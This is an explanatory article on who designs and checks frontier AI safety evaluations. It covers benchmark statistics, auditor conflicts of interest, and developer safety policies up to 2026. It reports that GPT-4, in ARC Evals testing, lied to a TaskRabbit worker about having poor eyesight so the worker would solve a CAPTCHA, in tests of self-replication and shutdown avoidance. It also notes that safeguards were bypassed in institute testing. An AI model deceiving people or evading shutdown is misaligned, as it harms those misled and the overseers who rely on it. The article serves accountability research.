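# Who sets the tests for frontier AI models, and who checks the testers

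## What a readiness evaluation is and who takes part in it

A readiness evaluation is one or more tests used to help decide whether to train an AI model further, deploy it or restrict it. Frontier models are general-purpose models that perform at or close to the best level of their day. The developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, carry out readiness evaluations before a release. A hospital, defence ministry or law firm faces a similar decision when it considers using a frontier model.

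Evaluators usually give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a template for documenting AI tests, sorts tests into those that guide training, help a buyer choose between models, assess readiness for deployment or serve research, because a method that suits one purpose may be inadequate for another. Someone deciding whether to release a model to the public has less room for error than an engineer who will repeat a test the next day.

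Developers test their own models and report the tests and safeguards at release in a document called a system card. An outside evaluator is any other body that tests a model or reviews the developer's tests. Some are government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Others are non-profits, such as METR, which studies how far models can act on their own, and SecureBio, which tests their abilities in biology. Others are consulting firms or university researchers. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads a non-profit that promotes laws on independent verification, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. An embedded assessor, a recent addition, is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal material. A data supplier is a company that sells developers training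 examples, human ratings, grading lists or practice environments, and some now run tests as well.

### The chain of choices

An evaluation's score depends on a series of choices, starting with which risk or use to test. The results won't cover a risk that nobody picks. UK AISI explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, that it had concentrated on areas with the greatest potential for harm, such as help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and on areas where a government has special expertise. The institute then maps a path from a capability to a real harm and designs the test around it. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read as if an inexperienced person wrote them.

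Evaluators next need tasks that represent the risk, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A high mark on a chemistry exam shows knowledge of chemistry, but claiming that it also shows an ability to help somebody build a weapon requires separate evidence. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily score. This guide for outside evaluators comes from NAAIMES, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

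Another problem is contamination, where a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them, so part of the score may reflect memory. Evaluators usually guard against this by keeping the questions private. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a voluntary testing programme with blind data, which it does not intend for training, according to Defense One (2026). But evaluators often have to send their questions to a model on the developer's computers, and UK AISI has asked for guarantees that developers will not log them.

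Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a model's best performance through better prompts, software tools, more attempts or extra training. It can change results substantially. In *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI raised the budget on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The length of task at which the best models had an 80% chance of success rose from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. The gains from a larger budget seem largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

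Elicitation can also inflate a score, because an evaluator who adjusts prompts on the same tasks used for the reported score will tend to overstate what the model can do. NAAIMES therefore suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70 to 80% of the tasks and reporting a score on the other 20 to 30%. Careful elicitation takes time, which evaluators often lack. NPR reported that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. The voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this describes 20 days as often necessary.

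Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but open-ended answers need a rubric, which is a written list of grading criteria, and a grader, which is now often another language model. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check these model graders against human judgement on a sample. Evaluators must also decide how to combine several attempts at one task. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds measures whether the model can do it at all, while requiring most attempts to succeed comes closer to measuring reliability.

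The score is then compared with a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which a developer's policy or a rule requires a given action. Since 2023, developers have mostly set their own thresholds in published policies. UK AISI aims to define in advance which results would exceed a threshold, and it writes down its methods, its scoring and the expected form of its results before it gets access to a model. Researchers call this preregistration. Without it, an evaluator can choose a convenient threshold after seeing the score. The remaining decisions are what to do about the result and how much of it to publish.

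| Choice | Who usually makes it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which risk or use to test | The developer; a government institute for its own tests | Regulators and specialists in the field concerned |
| Which tasks stand for it | The benchmark's authors: academics, developers, non-profits or data suppliers | Researchers with permission to read the tasks |
| How hard to elicit | Whoever runs the test, within the time and access that the developer grants | A second evaluator with the same access |
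| How to score | The benchmark's authors and the experts who write the rubric | Other experts who regrade a sample |
| Where the threshold lies | The developer | Legislators and standards bodies |
| What to do about the result | The developer's management | Its board, an auditor, or a regulator with legal powers |
| What to publish | The developer, and the outside evaluator where its contract allows | An auditor who can see the unpublished results |

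Most of the checks in the right-hand column require something the developer controls. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to non-public information depends on individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. It also says that release dates may force safety teams within the companies to narrow a test or sign it off early.

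An organisation can take part in a test without controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes design authority, which is control over what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which is control over computing power, money and access to models. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the paper found no record that Kenya ran a model. Across twelve African evaluation projects, those with design authority but not infrastructure authority were at most partly independent. The sample is small and the evidence comes from documents. An outside evaluator in London or California is in a comparable position if it depends on access that a developer can withdraw.

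### An invented example: 17 tasks out of 40

Suppose a rule requires a developer to restrict a model if it solves at least 20 of 40 hacking tasks. The evaluator allows one attempt per task, and the model solves 17, so the developer releases it without restrictions.

Forty tasks are a small sample, and the 95% interval around 42.5% runs from about 29% to 58%. This Wilson interval contains every true success rate p for which the observed 0.425 lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/40) of p. The true rate is the one the model would show over a very large number of similar tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian equivalent, for small test sets because the textbook formula usually gives error bars that are too narrow. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives the same advice for pass/fail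 data. Since the interval includes 50%, the true rate could be on either side of the bar. At the same success rate, the evaluator would need about 170 tasks before the whole interval fell below 50%. Tasks that require expert authors are expensive, which is why, as Bowyer and colleagues note, specialised benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds of them.

Suppose the evaluator instead allows three attempts per task and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose also that the model solves eight of the 23 failed tasks 30% of the time and can't solve the rest. Two further attempts give it a 51% chance of at least one success on each of the eight (1 − 0.7²), so it solves about four more tasks. The score is now 21 out of 40, and the developer must restrict the model. A larger budget could have the same effect. In UK AISI's cyber tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only once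 the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and 8% of 40 is about three tasks, just enough to reach the threshold. There is no obvious place to stop, either. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes tests in which a model could submit up to 999 answers in a single run.

A different mix of tasks could also lead to a restriction. Suppose the model solved 13 of 20 website tasks and 4 of 20 encryption tasks in the original set of 40. UK AISI has found that performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a gap like this is plausible. If the set instead had 30 website tasks and 10 encryption tasks, the model would solve 21 or 22 at the same success rates and would be restricted.

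The outcome can also change if the test stays the same but the threshold moves. If the rule set the limit at 40%, solving 16 tasks would be enough to trigger it. A more cautious rule might require a restriction unless the whole interval lay below 50%, and the model would fail that too, because its interval extends to 58%. Other changes can favour release. If the evaluator counted only tasks that the model solved in two attempts out of three, some of the original 17 would probably drop out.

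The model is the same in all these versions. The interval accounts only for chance in which 40 tasks of a given kind were drawn. It is calculated with the kind of task, the number of attempts and the threshold fixed, so it does not cover the differences between versions.

### Why the result is sociotechnical

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) calls AI systems sociotechnical because people and machines together determine whether a risk turns into harm. A test can show that a model writes false statements, but whether readers believe them depends on who those readers are, how the product presents the text and whether they have a trustworthy source to compare it with.

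An evaluation's result depends as much on people, contracts and incentives as on measurement. It can change with who wrote the rubric, how many days the agreement allows, and whether the evaluator hopes for access to the next model. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, although it says it takes no other payment from them, NPR reported. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that evaluation "is never neutral", since somebody has to decide what to measure and what counts as good enough. These decisions do not make every result arbitrary, but a reader needs to know who made them before relying on a result.

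### Four kinds of checking

Testing a model produces the 17 out of 40. It shows what one model did under one set of conditions.

Reviewing a test means examining the tasks, the rubric and the statistics. Suppose a reviewer finds faulty answer keys in six of the 23 tasks that the model failed. Without those six the score is 17 out of 34, exactly half, and the developer must restrict the model after all.

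An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, and covers more than a test of one model. An auditor might ask whether the developer released the version that the evaluator tested, or ran the 40 tasks several times and reported the lowest score. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover information security, the developer's internal use of its models and how it makes safety decisions.

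An accrediting body judges whether an evaluator is competent and independent, and can withdraw its approval. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), an earlier proposal for the European Union, lists vetting evaluators and auditing their methods as separate duties. Accreditation is still largely a plan. Under Singapore's framework, for example, a mechanism would come only "eventually", according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

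Accrediting an evaluator does not ensure that its tests are good, and a developer can pass a good test despite having a careless safety process. Two of the questions that have shaped the history of these arrangements are who sets the criteria and who reviews the evaluators. The criteria matter because whoever chose the 40 tasks, the single attempt and the bar of one half decided much of the outcome before the model began. As a partial answer to the second question, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a committee assign the evaluator and an independent fund pay it, so that those who provide the money do not control the work.

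Finally, an evaluator that also sells training data could write a test of medical advice and sell the developer practice material that closely resembles it. The model's score would rise, and an outsider who could see neither the test nor the training data would have no good way to tell whether the model had become better at medicine or only at that test.

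## What was known about auditors and their clients before 2023

An evaluator that sells training data to the developer it tests has two reasons to keep that developer happy. Accountants, vehicle inspectors and pollution auditors had similar conflicts of interest long before anyone tested a frontier model, and researchers had measured how those conflicts affected their reports. Some of the strongest evidence comes from factories in western India.

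### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the audit firm, which visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and smoke, and reports to the state's pollution board. The court's safeguards include limiting a firm to three years in a row at the same plant and letting the board strike off auditors who file false reports.

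The safeguards did not work well. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, before the study began, regulators, auditors and factories all said the system produced unreliable information. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

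The researchers worked with the pollution board on a two-year field experiment covering all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the existing system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
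- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

The researchers measured accuracy by subtracting the college's reading from the auditor's for each pollutant and dividing by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged those two figures. A perfect match scored zero. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

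At the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles and that 73% were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just under the limit, because it makes the plant look compliant without being suspiciously low.

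Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 28.8 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new rules reduced that gap by 23.4 points, cutting false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new rules, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms signing up for the new scheme. Some misreporting continued under the new rules, with auditors placing 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

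The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the control plants. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the board's penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few control plants had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although the researchers give reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

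Every plant under the new rules got all four parts, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. There is weaker evidence on two of them. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, but the researchers had not randomised that change separately. Auditors in the old system also reported more accurately when a college had recently rechecked one of their clients. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with rechecks, and if nobody checks, an auditor can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately.

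### What carries over to AI testing

The finding about incentives applies best to AI evaluation. The same audit firms reported differently when their clients could no longer choose or pay them, so an evaluator's competence and good reputation do not guarantee a reliable report. Repeat measurement is also a useful practice to borrow. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of tasks on the same model, without telling the first evaluator which ones.

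But the colleges had an agreed way to measure pollution. AI evaluators choose their own test settings, so a gap between two evaluators' scores wouldn't show that either was dishonest. Paying evaluators for accuracy requires a trusted reference measurement, which AI testing lacks for many risks. A second evaluator also needs the developer to give it access to the same version of the model. And readings bunched below the limit were easy to spot across hundreds of plants, whereas a developer releases only a few frontier models a year.

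Random assignment requires enough interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat more audit firms volunteered than the scheme needed, but few organisations can test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Money may also matter less in AI testing, because even an evaluator that charges developers no fees, such as METR, depends on them for access to their models. Later proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common pool would not remove that dependence unless someone also guaranteed access.

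The pollution board could also close a factory. The researchers expected plants to cut pollution only if an honest report would cost them more than cleaning up. A developer that sets its own threshold and decides what to do when a model crosses it faces much weaker pressure, so more accurate reports might change little about what it does.

### Enron and the reform of auditing

Duflo and colleagues (2013) knew of no enacted reform in any market that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. The best-known attempt followed the collapse of Enron, a US energy company, in 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms. Enron also paid Andersen $27 million for consulting, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), an inquiry by Enron's board concluded that Andersen had apparently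 failed in its professional responsibilities as auditor. Andersen had also earned $5.7 million for advice, including on how to account for the partnerships at the centre of the scandal.

Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times, "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client." He added that nobody yet had enough information to tell whether the fees had influenced Andersen's judgement. Andersen went out of business, and 28,000 people lost their jobs, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*.

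Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bans accounting firms from selling certain other services to companies whose accounts they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms. Brundage and colleagues modeled their "auditor of auditors" for AI on this board. The CFA Institute explains that firms may still sell an audit client services the Act does not prohibit, if the client's audit committee approves. Auditors now report to that committee rather than to management. But the client still chooses and pays its auditor, and Congress did not require companies to rotate auditors, although three former heads of the US securities regulator had supported doing so.

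There is some evidence for both the ban and the overseer. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on audits in many industries. In one study, financial auditors did worse work when the client seemed willing to buy other services from them later. In another, garages with more to sell to drivers were more likely to pass cars that failed emissions standards. A third study found no such effect on the quality of expert reports for takeover targets. Research on the overseer suggested that PCAOB inspections improved audits by driving weaker firms out of the market. The evidence on rotation was mixed, since a new auditor brings a fresh look but has to learn the client's business.

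### Auditing algorithms

By 2022, companies, journalists and academics were auditing software that screened job applicants, recognised faces or estimated the risk that a defendant would reoffend. Raji and colleagues wanted lawmakers to learn from older fields before requiring such audits. They compared 13 audit schemes, mostly American, covering subjects from children's toys and nursing homes to company accounts. In nine, the audited party chose and paid the auditor. Those nine schemes required any outside auditor chosen this way to be accredited. All 13 gave auditors some access to confidential records or premises, or to products for testing.

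People who audited algorithms from outside usually had no such access, and some risked being sued for trying to get it. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivered advertisements. Instagram threatened AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, with legal action, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. US anti-hacking law also worried researchers who collected data automatically from websites. Employees were at risk too, and Raji and colleagues cite Google's dismissal of internal researchers who had criticised large language models. These individual cases show that companies could retaliate, but not how often they did.

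A contract with the company did not guarantee good access either. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. ORCAA reviewed the documents for one of HireVue's assessments but did not independently test the company's data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped frame the questions for its own audit. Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit may differ little from an internal review if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

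The paper's remedies draw on Gujarat and the PCAOB. A regulator or accrediting body would choose the auditors, or a central fund would pay them. An oversight board would vet auditors, discipline them and decide whether to ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit. Professional standards would define when an auditor is protected from legal action, and an auditor who leaked secrets could lose their credentials. To protect a company's software, auditors could query it through a controlled interface, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does when it tests facial recognition. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is selective and that it examines each feature separately, although access, for instance, may do little good if the auditor isn't independent.

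In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) studied what auditors themselves thought. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved algorithm audits or was directly relevant to them, interviewed ten leading figures, and then sent a survey to contacts at all 189 organisations. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit, and the rest were mainly researchers and advocates. Most respondents were American, and only one auditor replied from each of Africa, Asia and South America.

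Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied documentation, and four of those seven linked to results. Several said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing such material. Yet when respondents named the best auditors in the field, they tended to choose people who published their methods and findings.

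Auditors said the biggest obstacles were companies' reluctance to be audited and the cost. Several interviewees said company lawyers preferred not to know about a problem, because knowing could create legal liability. Audits that did take place often had little effect. Four out of five auditors had recommended changes that the company had not made, and 65% had no commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time.

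No internal auditor reported lacking necessary access to data or technical details, but 58% of hired contractors and 50% of independent auditors did. The groups were very small, with at most 16 contractors and 11 independent auditors. But the pattern fits the cases that Raji and colleagues collected, and it suggests a trade-off between access and independence, since the auditors with the best access were the company's own employees.

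Nearly all respondents (95%) agreed that audits should be compulsory, but they disagreed on whether to require them for every AI system or only for high-stakes ones. Formal accreditation of auditors was among the least popular of 13 policy options. Costanza-Chock and colleagues nevertheless recommended a formal system for evaluating and possibly accrediting auditors. One reason to side with them is that the respondents included auditors, who would bear the cost of accreditation.

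Researchers had not agreed on what "third-party" meant. Costanza-Chock and colleagues use the term only for auditors who have no contract with the company, while Raji and colleagues also apply it to independent firms hired to do an audit. Pymetrics advertised its audit as third-party, although it had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Many researchers objected in an open letter.

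### Academic benchmarks

Before 2023, most public comparisons of language models came from benchmarks, often written by academics with no client to please. One widely used benchmark was MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. Students collected the questions from free online sources.

Researchers without a client could test for a risk that others had neglected. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested how well commercial software identified the gender of people with different skin tones. NIST had been testing facial recognition regularly, but Raji and colleagues note that it did not measure differences between demographic groups until after that study. When it did, it found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white people.

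MMLU's questions and answers were both public, so any researcher could inspect the test or repeat a result. This also allowed the questions to end up in training data. For some other benchmarks, such as GLUE, a 2018 set of language tasks, the test answers were private and a server scored submissions.

Companies could also run a public test themselves and advertise the result. Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate" across demographic groups when tested with a method from the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. Raji and colleagues point out that this claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview obtained its photographs of faces.

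Reviewers usually read a benchmark paper before a conference or journal accepted it, but they rarely checked every question. Nobody had a formal duty to check the benchmark again after publication, so a wrong answer could stay in the scoring key until another researcher noticed it and the authors chose to correct it.

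## Developers write their own thresholds, from 2023

Academic benchmarks ranked models but set no pass mark. MMLU could show a developer that its new model knew more chemistry than the last one, but there was no agreed point at which that knowledge became a reason to hold the model back. No regulator had set one either. When OpenAI let outsiders look for dangerous abilities in GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, the testers had no threshold to test against.

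### ARC Evals and GPT-4

The outsiders included ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a California non-profit. The team, which later became METR, wanted to know whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers, acquire money and avoid being shut down. Researchers connected the model to a program that let it run code and hand work to copies of itself, then gave it parts of the task. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight.

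OpenAI's GPT-4 system card reported ARC's preliminary finding that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. The finding is weaker because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the task) and did not test the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better. The card described ARC's access as early but did not give the number of days. ARC published its own account within a week of the release, so readers had more than OpenAI's summary. Neither document named a result that would have delayed the release.

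### The first policies and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of capability with the protections each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

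OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024.

Four days later, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below those thresholds. The companies were to publish their thresholds by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

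Companies were to set their own thresholds, with input from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate". The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with published policies, but not Mistral AI or Samsung, which had both signed the commitments in Seoul.

### Two government institutes test Claude 3.5 Sonnet

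The Seoul commitments also asked companies to explain what part outsiders played in assessing risk. Government institutes were beginning to do some of that work. In June 2024 Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release to the UK institute, which shared its results with its new US counterpart. Two months later the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release.

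Both institutes then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, 2024. With limited time and resources, they tested the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards against misuse. The US institute got around the built-in safeguards in most of its attempts and obtained answers that the model should have refused to give.

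Anthropic received the findings before the release, and the institutes published them in a joint report on November 19, four weeks after the release. This went further than ARC's work on GPT-4, because two public bodies published detailed results under their own names. But neither institute could block a release, and Anthropic's own policy determined which result would require stronger protections. The US institute soon brought in Scale AI, a data supplier, to help with testing.

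### Who decides under the current policies

The latest versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of July 2026; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2; and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1. All three companies make the main decisions themselves.

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts a threshold | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company staff, with review by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Company staff |
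| Who judges that a model has reached it | The same two people, using a report by in-house experts | Company leaders, on the advisory group's recommendation | Company staff and internal councils |
| Who may change it | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leaders, on the advisory group's recommendation | The company |
| What outside review it promises | Compulsory in some cases, described below | Outside tests where OpenAI considers them warranted and feasible | Outside involvement "where required or appropriate" |

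Anthropic has the most detailed procedure. Every three to six months, its experts write a Risk Report on its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway.

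At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can anonymously flag suspected breaches of the policy. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

Anthropic must get an outside review of the Risk Report itself only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. The company's officers, its board or the trust decide whether too much has been removed. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand a review in other cases, and Anthropic needs its approval to appoint a reviewer.

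When a review does take place, the reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on it and similar firms for revenue. Anthropic promises to show the reviewer the report with only legally necessary redactions and to let it publish anything except confidential information.

An early review took place on weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed one part of the August 2026 report for METR, working only from Anthropic's text. While they were writing, Anthropic had the power to redact their review or veto its publication. It did neither, and they kept all their conclusions.

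OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, reviews the evidence and recommends a decision. Company leaders can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the process. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices meet California's legal requirements and the EU Code of Practice. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions.

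Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra protections. The February 2025 version named internal councils that would approve the company's response when a model came close to one. Google DeepMind (2025) later described a fuller process that ends in an explicit judgement on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added a second set of levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but found the new governance section thin and said the company still relied on internal judgement.

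The companies disagree about which dangers need a threshold. In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework and removed persuasion from the areas it tracked. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk. OpenAI said it would address the problem through its usage rules instead. Five months later Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation, so a persuasive model could cross a threshold there but not at OpenAI.

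### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to hold back a dangerous model whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

By early 2026 it had become hard to apply the policy's threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. As an extra precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

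Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it said drew on more than two years' experience with the old policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest protections are now among the recommendations, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

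Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be more dangerous than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

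A narrower duty to delay remains. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model, the company will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk and its own protections fall short of theirs. In other cases it may pause but does not have to. Anthropic clarified this in version 3.1 after readers found the wording unclear.

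Anthropic made this change because its leaders judged that competitors would probably not stop and that pausing alone would do more harm than good. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed the new text, and the board approved it after consulting the trust. No outside body had to agree. Anthropic will also decide whether it has a significant lead, although it admits it will often lack the information to tell.

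The collective action argument has some force, because a pause by one company does not stop the others. But it is a prediction about competitors by a company that would lose revenue if it paused, and outsiders cannot test it in advance. The revision also changed the thresholds themselves. The current policy has none for entry-level research, the one that Anthropic had found hard to rule out. To cross the current threshold, a model must be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must dramatically accelerate progress. The timing shows that a developer can change a threshold just as a model approaches it, though it does not prove that Anthropic meant to escape the old one.

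### Deciding whether AI has doubled the pace of progress

Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, with much of the change plausibly due to AI's contribution to research. The definition refers to progress, not researchers' productivity. Suppose that in a normal year, more computing power and better algorithms together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Two normal years would then produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the rate of progress has doubled if the company achieves that gain in one year.

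Anthropic uses two baselines for the comparison. One is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe directly, and the other is the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models before such help. In July 2026 the company added that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress declined so much that the overall pace stayed level. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace would not indicate.

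Outsiders soon disagreed with the company about the result. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read her colleagues' findings, wrote that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed".

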